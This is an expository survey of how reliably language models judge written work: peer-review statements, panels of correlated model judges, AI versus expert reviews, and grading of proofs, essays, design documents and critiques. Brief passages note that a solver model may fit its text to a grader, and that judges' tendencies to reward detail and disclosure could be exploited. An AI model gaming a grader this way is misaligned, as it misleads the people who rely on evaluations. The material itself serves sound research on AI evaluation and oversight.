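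Researchers could test this directly by reusing the altered papers. They would write a review statement describing each planted flaw, such as "The abstract reports a higher accuracy than the results table." The judge would assess the statement once with the original paper, where it is false, and once with the altered paper, where it is true. Experts would not need to label the statements, but someone would still have to check that each edit worked. As a control, researchers would also make a neutral edit to each paper. If planting the flaw changed 70 of 100 verdicts in the right direction and a neutral edit changed 15, the judge would be responding to the evidence in roughly 55 cases.

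This design would also prevent a judge from succeeding by using comment length, which worked well on ReviewFact. Each statement would appear once as true and once as false with the same wording, so a judge that relied only on length, tone or phrasing would have an AUROC of 50%. *HalluPeer* instead alters the review and keeps the paper fixed, so a detector can learn what planted sentences look like.

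The paired test works only for statements that the paper can settle, so it could not cover complaints about novelty or matters of taste.

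## Whether a second model is an independent check (panels and model-judged comparisons)

An area chair who doubts a judge model's verdict can ask another model for a second opinion, but this is only useful if the two models tend to make different mistakes. Some systems already include such a check. In the ICLR trial, one call to Claude checked the suggestions that other calls had drafted, and ReviewMap took a vote among three models on every label.

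### Three judges and a vote

Suppose three judge models each give the right verdict on 80% of review statements, and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, the majority is right whenever all three are right or exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 89.6%

If all three judges make identical errors, the majority is right 80% of the time, the same as one judge alone, so the conference gains no accuracy by paying for the other two.

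Agreement is also weaker evidence when judges share their errors. Three judges who are each right 80% of the time and err independently would all agree on 52% of statements and be right about 98% of those. If the three were identical, they would always agree but still be right only 80% of the time. An area chair who sees only three matching verdicts can't tell which kind of panel produced them.

*Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026), a study of models that select papers for literature reviews, uses the Condorcet jury theorem to argue for several judges. According to the theorem, a majority vote becomes more accurate as independent judges are added, provided each is right more than half the time. The study adds that language models' errors are most likely correlated.

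When defects are rare, a judge can be right about most sentences and still miss most of the deficient ones, and a majority vote can then miss even more. On ReviewCritique, GPT-4 found only 34% of the deficient sentences. If three independent judges each had that recall and GPT-4's false-alarm rate of about 13%, a majority vote would raise precision from 15% to 28% but lower recall to 27%.

Real models fall somewhere between independent and identical. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) had two models judge the same fixed claims and measured a correlation of 0.25 between their errors. If each judge has an error rate e and their errors have a correlation ρ, then

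share of statements both get wrong = e² + ρe(1 − e)

If each judge is wrong 20% of the time (e = 20%), both are wrong 4% of the time when their errors are independent, 8% when the correlation is 0.25 and 20% when their errors are identical. At 0.25, a judge would repeat the other's mistake 40% of the time, twice as often as an independent judge would. The study also cites earlier findings that the correlation rises as models become more capable, so newer models could be more accurate but less useful as checks on one another.

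A few expert verdicts can help estimate a panel's accuracy, which can't be determined by counting agreements alone. *Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) gives an invented example in which three AI reviewers nominate 200 of 1,000 submissions and experts accept 120 of those. Among the accepted papers that reviewer 3 didn't nominate, 30 were nominated by reviewer 1 alone, 30 by reviewer 2 alone, and 6 by both. If reviewers 1 and 2 err independently, all three reviewers missed about 30 × 30 / 6 = 150 acceptable papers. If the errors of reviewers 1 and 2 are positively correlated, the number missed is higher. A conference could use the same calculation to estimate how many deficient statements every judge on a panel had missed.

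### Eight models and 1,404 submissions

The largest test of a panel so far used models as reviewers. In *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, Wei, Mueller and colleagues (2026) had up to eight models from different families review 1,404 submissions to six machine learning conferences between 2021 and 2025. A single model's scores agreed with a human reviewer's about as well as another human's did, but pooling the models helped surprisingly little. Eight models together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, and their scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as those of humans.

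A rough calculation shows how correlation limits a panel. If n equally accurate reviewers have errors with correlation ρ, averaging their scores is worth as much as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. If human errors were independent and each model were as accurate as a human, the value of 2.4 to 3.0 would imply a correlation of 0.24 to 0.33 between models. As n grows, the formula approaches 1/ρ, so even a hundred such models would be worth only three or four humans. Human errors are somewhat correlated too, which means that the true figure for the models is probably higher.

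Even pooled, all eight written reviews still missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026) reports that a model made these comparisons, with checks against human annotations, and that the main measure gave no credit for concerns that only the AI reviewers raised. Some of the missed weaknesses may also have been deficient criticisms, which a good reviewer should leave out.

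Letting the models read one another's reviews brought their ratings closer together but no closer to the human ratings. Wei and colleagues tried six remedies, including using more varied models, pointing out missed weaknesses and discouraging conformity. None both restored independence and improved the panel's scores.

The study then gave the reviews to nine models acting as area chairs. All nine disagreed with the conference's decision on 11.2% of submissions when they read AI reviews, compared with 5.8% when they read human reviews. Some of that gap is expected, since the conferences had based their decisions on those same human reviews. But the result shows that nine matching recommendations can come from one shared source of error.

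In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, the study behind PeerReview Bench, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) also found that different AI reviewers' criticisms of Nature-family papers overlapped in 21.0% of pairs, compared with 3.1% for human reviewers.

The difference in review length probably exaggerates this gap. The AI reviewers could list at most five criticisms and averaged 4.2, while humans averaged 8.8, so two AI reviews contain far fewer pairs of criticisms that could differ. If the percentages refer to pairs of individual criticisms, a human's criticism has on average 8.8 × 3.1% = 0.27 matches in another human's review, and an AI reviewer's has 4.2 × 21.0% = 0.88 matches in another AI review. By that measure, AI reviews overlap about three times as much as human reviews, rather than seven times. About a quarter of the AI criticisms had no human counterpart, so one model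 can add something to a human panel even if a second model adds much less.

Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, found that AI reviewers' scores had a correlation of 0.49 with one another but only 0.15 with human scores. This weak agreement with humans differs from Wei and colleagues' result, perhaps because the two studies used different models and review procedures. Both studies found that models agree with one another more than their agreement with people would suggest.

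None of these studies measured how often judge models make the same mistake about a review statement. A small check in *Auditing AI peer reviewers* is closer to that task. A panel of models decided whether each review had mentioned a planted error, and a researcher repeated 132 of the decisions for one paper without seeing the panel's answers. The researcher and the panel agreed on 127. In the other five, the panel decided that the review had mentioned the error and the researcher decided that it hadn't. All five would fall on the same side by chance about one time in sixteen, so this is only a hint of a shared bias. If the bias is real, adding more judges of the same kind won't remove it.

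A human reviewer may not be an independent check either. *Fighting Fire with Fire* warns that reviewers who privately use similar models will make correlated errors, which a journal's editors can't easily observe. *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026) finds that ICLR reviews of the same paper have become less independent in content as well as wording, but does not establish how much of the change comes from language models.

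### Machine reviews against well-paid experts

Shared error matters even more when one model judges another's work. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, used GPT-5.5 as the main judge to compare whole reviews by humans with whole reviews by Claude Opus 4.8. They concluded that the AI reviews were better on every measure they could construct.

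The human reviews set a high standard. They came from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to comment on drafts before authors submit them to a journal. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the quality of the review they received as high or very high. The study covers 124 papers and 134 human reviews. Claude reviewed each paper twice, once with the experts' instructions and no tools, and once with a purpose-written prompt and web search.

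Dolan (2026) reports in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* that GPT-5.5 compared each pair of reviews in both orders and counted a win only if it preferred the same review both times. The table lists the results by judge. Most of the figures appear in 新浪网's *人类审稿被AI一波团灭！哈佛派出最强专家，错误率高达3倍* (2026), a Chinese news article about the study.

| Measure | Judge | Result |
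|---|---|---|
| Overall ranking, from the reviews alone | GPT-5.5 | No wins for human reviews |
| Overall ranking, with the paper | GPT-5.5 | AI review preferred in at least 132 of 134 pairs |
| Ranking in seven areas | GPT-5.5 | AI reviews won 92% to 100% |
| Rating from 0 to 10 | GPT-5.5 | AI 8.7, human 6.0 |
| False claims about the paper | A language model, with 90 verdicts rechecked by people | AI 5.5%, human 15.9% |
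| Invented references | Lookup in databases | None among 651 in the AI reviews |
| Preferred review, from the reviews alone | Three former journal editors | AI review chosen in 26 of 30 judgements |

The areas were theory, methods, weaknesses, framing, communication, figures and tables, and sources. On sources, Claude won 62% of comparisons without web access and all of them with it.

The count of false claims is the measure closest to judging review statements. A model split each review into claims and marked a claim wrong only if the paper under review directly contradicted it. It marked wrong 152 of 956 claims in human reviews and 57 of 1,039 in reviews by Claude without web access. People rechecked 90 of the verdicts and agreed with 87. In the other three, the model had wrongly faulted Claude. The model also caught all 258 false statements that the researchers had planted by changing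 a few words.

Planted reversals are probably easier to catch than reviewers' own errors, as the results on HalluPeer and ReviewFact suggest. The judge might also misread a paper in the same way as Claude and accept Claude's false claim. For shared misreadings to explain the whole difference, Claude would need to have made about 165 false claims, 108 more than the judge found, and the judge would need to have missed nearly two thirds of them while catching every human error. That seems unlikely, although a smaller bias is quite possible. The human recheck of 90 verdicts is good evidence against such a bias only if it included plenty of Claude's claims that the judge had accepted.

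### Do models prefer text like their own?

King and Worthington raise this objection and cite evidence that models can prefer text written by other models. They chose a judge from a different company for this reason. They also had Claude rewrite all 134 human reviews in its own style without changing the arguments. The rewritten reviews still won no comparisons, and their average rating fell slightly, from 5.93 to 5.87. Claude's reviews also won all 44 comparisons between reviews of similar length. AI reviews won over 90% of the time whether Claude reviewed and GPT judged or the reverse.

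These checks make it unlikely that wording or length explains the result. They can't rule out that both models favor reviews that cover certain topics, because a rewritten review keeps the human's choice of points. For example, the human reviews averaged 2.95 out of 10 on figures and tables, and many did not mention the figures. GPT-5.5 and Claude may both score a review lower for this omission, even if the expert saw nothing in the figures worth mentioning.

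Li makes this objection, citing Baumann and colleagues on how alike models think. Baumann and colleagues found that AI reviewers write similar reviews and give similar scores, but they did not test a model that chooses between two reviews. They also had a model rewrite papers, and AI reviewers scored the rewritten papers 0.45 points higher on average. This suggests that models give higher scores to polished text, but it doesn't show whether the scores rose because the prose was machine-written or because it was clearer.

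In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) analysed more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from three conferences and found evidence against a simple preference by models for model-assisted papers. At ICLR, reviewers who appeared to use a language model gave scores 0.25 points higher than other reviewers to human-written papers, and 0.63 points higher to papers that also showed signs of model use. The difference between these two increases disappeared once they controlled for the papers' quality. Model-assisted reviews were more lenient towards weak papers in general, and model-assisted papers were more often weak.

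Humans wrote most of those reviews with a model's help, so the finding may not apply to GPT-5.5 judging alone. It does show that a difference in quality can easily look like a preference for machine text. King and Worthington's comparison has the same problem in reverse, since a judge that always prefers AI reviews could be biased or could be right.

### What the editors could assess

The three editors are the study's main protection against a bias shared by models. Li objects that the editors had not read the papers as closely as the authors or a dedicated reviewer would, and so could not assess the reviews' scientific depth. An editor who sees only two reviews can tell which is clearer and more specific, but would find it much harder to tell whether "the speed claim fails" identifies the main flaw in the invented spam filter paper or misreads it.

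GPT-5.5's recheck with the full papers only partly answers this, because the judge is again a model. King and Worthington report no comparison in which people read the papers and then chose between the reviews.

The 30 judgements also provide less evidence than 30 independent ones would, because all three editors judged the same ten pairs. One editor always chose the AI review, and the editors agreed with one another 80% of the time. These figures imply that they split on three pairs, and that a majority chose the human review in only one. The AI review therefore won nine of the ten pairs, which is still a clear preference, but the 95% interval for the underlying rate runs from about 55% to nearly 100%.

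新浪网 also reports that the editors agreed with GPT-5.5 more often (87%) than with one another. This adds no support for the model judge. GPT-5.5 never chose a human review, so the 87% is just the editors' 26 votes out of 30.

Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, lists further objections. A model generated the dimensions on which GPT-5.5 compared the reviews, and nobody checked these against dimensions chosen by people. The editors were apparently not experts in the papers' fields, and nearly all the papers were quantitative. Erz nevertheless credits the authors with extensive robustness checks.

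King and Worthington had already answered part of the criticism in their first version, dated 22 October, which included the style test and the editors. Six days later, they revised the paper and gave the robustness checks their own section. In the revision, they also acknowledge that they did not measure whether authors improved their papers more after reading the AI reviews.

### Setting the model-judged measures aside

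The rankings by area, the ratings and the tests of length and style all depend on the model judge. Without it, the remaining evidence is the editors' preference on ten papers and the finding that the AI reviews' references were real. The rechecked verdicts lend some support to the lower error rate, but people did not do the full count themselves. This is enough to show that Claude can write reviews that experienced editors find better than good human ones, but not that the reviews are better in all seven areas or more accurate.

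Other studies with human judges partly fill the gap. In Kim and colleagues' study, scientists with matching expertise read the papers and judged the criticisms. On a combined measure of correctness, significance and evidence, GPT-5.2's criticisms scored 60.0% and those of each paper's top-rated human reviewer scored 48.2%. This result addresses Li's worry about depth better than the editors' votes do. However, the limit of five criticisms may have helped GPT-5.2, because it could leave out its weaker points. The AI reviewers also made more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated human, contrary to what King and Worthington's error counts would suggest. The findings may differ because the two studies used different models as reviewers, and because a criticism can be wrong without containing a claim that the paper directly contradicts.

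King and Worthington cite two smaller comparisons with opposite results. At a cardiology journal, two editors rated AI-written reviews higher than human ones on five of seven criteria, without knowing which were which. At *BMJ Open*, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT.

Authors also disagree about whether human or AI reviews are better. Li cites a study in which authors rated human reviews better on everything except clarity and politeness. Authors in AAAI's survey preferred the AI reviews in more categories, but complained of nitpicking and weak judgement of the big picture. Authors know their papers better than any editor does, but Li concedes that they may favour whichever review means less work for them.

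## Grading other written arguments (proofs, essays, design documents and critiques)

Judging review statements is hard because faults are rare, some of the evidence lies outside the paper, and experts disagree about what counts as a fault. Other written arguments differ on each of these points, so a model that grades one kind well may grade another badly.

| Text | Is there a right answer? | How common are faults in the tests? | Where is the evidence? |
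|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | Yes on validity; partial credit follows a convention | Common: experts failed about two thirds of the main test set | Mostly in the proof, sometimes in theorems it cites |
| Essay | No: the standard is a human rater's score | Nothing to count, since raters score overall quality | In the essay |
| Design document | Yes for contradictions and broken agreements, often not for design choices | Unknown in practice; one experiment planted nine per document | Partly in conversations and code outside the document |
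| Critique of another text | Yes for factual claims, often not for how much a fault matters | Varies: over a quarter were invalid in one experiment | In the criticised text and sometimes beyond it |

### Proofs

Proofs should be the easiest of the four to grade, because each step either follows from the earlier ones or doesn't. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang et al., 2025), from Google DeepMind, tested how well models grade them. Its dataset, IMO-GradingBench, contains 1,000 model-written solutions to problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, with grades from human experts. A judge model had to call each solution correct, almost correct, partly correct or incorrect, without seeing a reference solution. The four categories were about equally common, so guessing would be right about 25% of the time. The best model,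 OpenAI's o3, was right 54.0% of the time.

A grader that Luong and colleagues built on Gemini 2.5 Pro looked much better. When it scored proofs by 14 models, its average score for each model had a correlation of 0.93 to 0.96 with the experts' average. The grader had a reference solution and grading guidelines, which probably helped. But averaging also hides errors on single proofs. If a grader is typically off by 3 points per proof, as often too high as too low, its average over 30 proofs would be off by only about 3/√30 = 0.55 points. Such a grader would be accurate enough to rank models but not to grade one student's proof.

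Judges with a reference solution can still do fairly well on single proofs. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, three inexpensive open models graded all 1,000 solutions this way. The best model agreed with the experts on whether a solution should pass in 87.3% of cases, compared with 65.9% for failing every solution. The experts had failed about one in seven of the solutions that all three models passed. Of these 45 solutions, 32 were near misses that the experts had graded 4 or 5 out of 7. A pass required at least 6, and the models could give only 0, 1, 6 or 7.

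The newest result is less encouraging. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted subtle errors in correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 US olympiad, then had models grade 48 of these solutions from 0 to 7. Two experts agreed with each other at a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.76. The models stayed below 0.70 even with a reference solution and a marking scheme, and none exceeded 0.53 without them.

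An error in an otherwise correct solution is probably harder to notice than the errors in a failed attempt. The set is also small. The models that Ospanov and colleagues studied most closely, such as Gemini 3 Pro, are no longer the strongest, so current models may do better.

Ospanov and colleagues improved some models by having them argue for each grade. The model first writes a justification for every grade from 0 to 7. It then repeatedly picks a grade and rates how fair its justification is. At round t, it picks the grade g with the highest value of

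μ_g + c√(2 ln t / N_g)

where μ_g is that grade's average rating so far, N_g is how many times the model has rated it, and c sets how strongly to favour grades with few ratings. The model therefore spends most of its effort on the grades still in contention. This raised Gemini 3 Pro's kappa to 0.63, from 0.46 with a majority vote over 16 attempts, but left DeepSeek-V4-Flash at 0.66. The procedure needs a reference solution, which the referee of a new theorem doesn't have.

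A single grade also depends on chance and on the version of the model. In *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026), a Nemotron model graded 90 proofs that people had also graded. Its single grades correlated with the human grades at 0.56, and the average of five grades per proof correlated at 0.73. Gemini 2.5 graded the same proofs 0.34 points higher than Gemini 3.1.

### What a proof checker settles

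A proof assistant such as Lean removes this uncertainty for proofs in a formal language, because it checks every step mechanically. If Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms. A reader still has to decide whether that statement is the intended one, because, as *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) explains, a formal statement can be provable and still mean something other than what the mathematician wrote. For example, Lean will accept a proof that a − b is never negative for natural numbers a and b, because it defines subtraction on natural numbers so that 2 − 3 is 0. A reader who took this for ordinary subtraction would think that Lean had confirmed something false.

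A student's argument can contain a mistake even though the theorem is true, and a formal proof that uses different steps won't reveal the mistake. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) therefore splits a written proof into parts before formalising it, so that the formal steps correspond to the written ones.

Models can help to compare formal statements with the originals. The judge in *Beyond the Library* (2026) compares the two directly, and also compares the original with a translation of the Lean code back into ordinary language. But mismatches are hard to find. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 460 pairs of informal and formal statements. GPT-6 Astra did best, with an F1 of 47.8% on mismatches, but it found every mismatch in only 4.5% of the pairs that had two or more. Still, people have far less to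 read when Lean checks the proof, because a theorem's statement is usually much shorter than its proof.

Without a formal proof, people may not be able to check the grader. *IMProofBench* (2025), a test of research-level problems, had several experts grade the same solutions. Some marked a solution wrong because they didn't know that a result it cited existed. A judge model that recognised the result would lose marks for disagreeing with them.

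Using a second model avoids this problem, but the solver and reviewer may share errors. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026), GPT models proposed resolutions for 125 of 200 conjectures from recent preprints, and a language model reviewed them. The study treats these resolutions as candidates for that reason. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) suggests comparing automatic grades with expert grades as a partial check, since a gap may mean that the solver has fitted its text to the grader.

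### Essays

An essay has no correct score apart from the ones that human raters give it. *Close in Order, Off in Scale* (Rangel and Davalos, 2026) tested 22 models on scoring essays by American school students from 1 to 6 with the official rubric. Human raters of these essays agree at a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.745, and 0.70 is a common minimum for automated scoring. The best of 18 open models reached 0.604 agreement with the human scores on 1,000 essays. Claude Fable 5.1 reached 0.748 on 50 of them, which matches the human figure, but with so few essays the 95% interval runs from 0.59 to 0.85.

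The open models rarely gave extreme scores. They gave a 2, 3 or 4 to 97% of essays, compared with 85% for the human raters, and their scores averaged only 4.0 on essays that the raters had given a 6. Taking the median score of the three best models didn't help, because all three made this mistake.

The models' scores also correlated less with essay length (0.42 for the typical model) than the human raters' scores did (0.73). *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) found a similar difference on the same collection of essays and attributed most of the models' bias to how strictly they marked.

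It is unclear whether the models or the raters are wrong here. Longer essays may deserve higher scores, since developing an argument takes words, or length may simply impress the raters. All labels of essay quality come from raters, so a model that gives less weight to length than people do could be either less accurate or fairer. Padding essays with useless text, as Goldberg and colleagues did with reviews, would help show which explanation is right.

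Rangel and Davalos then used 100 human-scored essays to learn how length and model scores translate into human scores. Length alone reached a kappa of 0.688, higher than any open model, much as length outperformed GPT-5.5 on ReviewFact. Adding the average score of the three best models raised this to 0.758. With one set of 100 essays, the formula was

s = −6.91 + 0.57m + 1.39 ln(number of words)

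where m is the models' average score. A 610-word essay that all three models gave a 3 had an s of 3.68, which falls in the band for a 4. A 200-word essay with the same model scores would get a 2. The formula predicts the raters' scores well, but a school that used it would give students a reason to pad their essays.

Style may sway model graders more than length does. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), experts ranked human-written literature reviews above model-written ones, while a Qwen judge strongly preferred the model-written ones. On overall usefulness, the judge gave the human reviews an Elo rating (a score based on wins and losses) of 310 and GPT-5.2's reviews 2,490. The paper suggests that the judge mistook model-like fluency for quality. This comparison alone can't separate style from content, but the judge agreed moderately well with experts on which reviews covered the expected papers.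 It agreed with them less on whether the evidence supported a review's claims.

### Design documents

A software design document describes what a program should do before anyone builds it. A reader can spot some faults from the text alone, such as a claim that a program emits ten events when the list contains twelve. Other faults require outside information to spot, such as a five-minute timeout when the developer had asked for 60 seconds.

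Farrag (2026), in *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review*, planted nine defects in each of 47 public design documents. Three were visible in the text, three broke an agreement that appeared only in a scripted conversation about the design, and three omitted a decision made in that conversation. Claude Opus reviewed each document three times with the conversation and three times without it. The table shows the share of defects it found.

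| Planted defect | Document and conversation | Document only |
|---|---|---|
| Visible in the document | 87.5% | 88.4% |
| Omitted decision | 94.8% | 62.4% |
| Broken agreement | 98.3% | 0.2% |

The last figure is low by design, because Farrag discarded broken agreements that a model could spot from the document alone. Still, the results show that how well a model judges depends heavily on whether it can see the evidence, as with review statements about novelty.

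Farrag made separate calls to Opus, GLM and Qwen to decide which defects a review had found. These judges compared the review's findings with descriptions of the nine planted defects and six sham defects that were not in the document. They proposed matches, then reconsidered them in fresh calls. A defect counted as found if all three judges matched it at first or two confirmed it later.

To test the judges, Farrag had another model write findings that correctly described the planted defects. The judges recognised 3,362 of the 3,384 findings (99.3%). They also credited reviews with finding 26 of 2,256 sham defects (1.2%), but some of those credits may have been correct, since a reviewer can make the same false claim that a sham describes.

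These are excellent results, but matching a finding to a known defect is much easier than deciding whether the finding is true. The document-only reviews contained 23 findings on average, of which about 18 matched no planted defect. Farrag did not assess whether these were real problems, so the experiment measures recall but not precision. The experiment also has no independent human labels for the matches. Two versions of the judging instructions gave different answers on 114 cases. Farrag asked two more models about those cases, and the two models disagreed with each other on 81. The judges are probably much less reliable on borderline cases than on the clear findings Farrag used to test them.

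### Critiques that help people judge

A model can also supply only a critique and leave the verdict to a person. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) tested this at OpenAI with summaries of stories and articles. Some of the summaries contained a deliberate flaw that was hard to spot. People found these flaws 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time when they could see eight critiques from a model.

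The people with help also reported more faults overall, and the summary's writer considered 71% of their criticisms valid, compared with 73% for people without help. This matters because a persuasive critic could make people report more faults without making them better at finding real ones. The deliberate flaws gave Saunders and colleagues a known answer to check against.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, applied the idea to computer code. They trained a model called CriticGPT on human ratings of critiques, mostly of code in which contractors had planted bugs. CriticGPT caught more planted bugs than paid human reviewers did, but it also invented more. Longer lists of problems were more likely to include the real bug and more likely to include an imaginary one. McAleese and colleagues controlled this by generating 28 critiques for each answer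 and choosing the one with the highest value of

predicted quality + λ × number of passages criticised

The predicted quality came from a model trained on the human ratings. A higher λ favours longer critiques, which catch more bugs but also report more that don't exist. McAleese and colleagues did not know which value of λ would help people most.

OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports that people with CriticGPT's help wrote more complete critiques than people alone and invented fewer problems than CriticGPT alone. People with this help outperformed people without it 60% of the time.

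CriticGPT also criticised answers that a person had rated flawless. When other people read its criticism, they lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. People who rechecked flawless answers without a critique did so in 6%. These answers had no planted faults, so persuasion may explain some of the difference. The 24% also covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem, and those were probably worse already.

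### Persuasive but unsound

*Tampered ML*, the test with original and flawed experiment designs, is the closest recent successor to this work, but it uses models as judges. Claude Opus 5 chose the original in both presentation orders for 77.9% of the 1,858 pairs, where guessing would give 25%. When models chose the flawed design, they had often detected the flaw but discounted it. They treated extra detail as rigour, gave credit for disclosing the flaw, or accepted a bad choice because it was common practice. A writer could exploit all three tendencies without improving the experiment.

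Scoring one design at a time, which is closer to ordinary grading, was harder. Opus 5 gave the original a higher score than the flawed version in 68.8% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Written reviews of both designs helped models choose between them, so critiques can help both model and human judges.

Some of the apparent errors may be reasonable disagreements. People with graduate training in machine learning checked 210 pairs and accepted 166 as containing a real and consequential flaw. For most of the rest, they agreed that the edit had changed the experiment but not that it had clearly made the experiment worse. They rejected about a third of the pairs that three leading models had all failed. Planting a flaw therefore doesn't guarantee a correct label when the question is how much a design choice matters.

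Reading the same AI critique may also make human judges' ratings more alike. In a small trial in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated an ICLR 2025 paper after reading the same AI critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while its original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The averages are similar, at 5.25 and 5.75, but the new ratings are much closer together. One paper is very little evidence, and the raters were not the original reviewers. But if the critique did anchor them, an area chair could easily mistake their ratings for four independent opinions.

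Conversely, readers may ignore a correct critique. *Precise but Uncoupled* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of organising models to solve 4,181 competition-level mathematics problems. In a pipeline, a reviewer model sent critiques to a separate solver. In a group discussion, three models shared a draft answer and all had to approve it.

| | Pipeline | Group discussion |
|---|---|---|
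| Warnings that were right | 86.1% | 64.4% |
| Useful critiques followed by a changed answer | 33.6% | 93.5% |
| Problems solved | 85.2% | 89.2% |

The pipeline's reviewer was more precise, but its critiques changed the answer much less often. Requiring the solver to acknowledge each critique lowered accuracy. Placing the critique directly in the solver's working text helped but didn't close the gap. The two arrangements differ in many ways, so the results can't show that unused critiques alone explain the difference in problems solved.

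Only models read these critiques, and people might respond differently. Reviewers in the ICLR trial ignored most of the feedback, but nobody knows how much of it was correct. Researchers could plant known faults in the texts and record human judges' verdicts before and after they read a critique. They could then count how often a correct critique fixed a wrong verdict and how often a false critique caused one.
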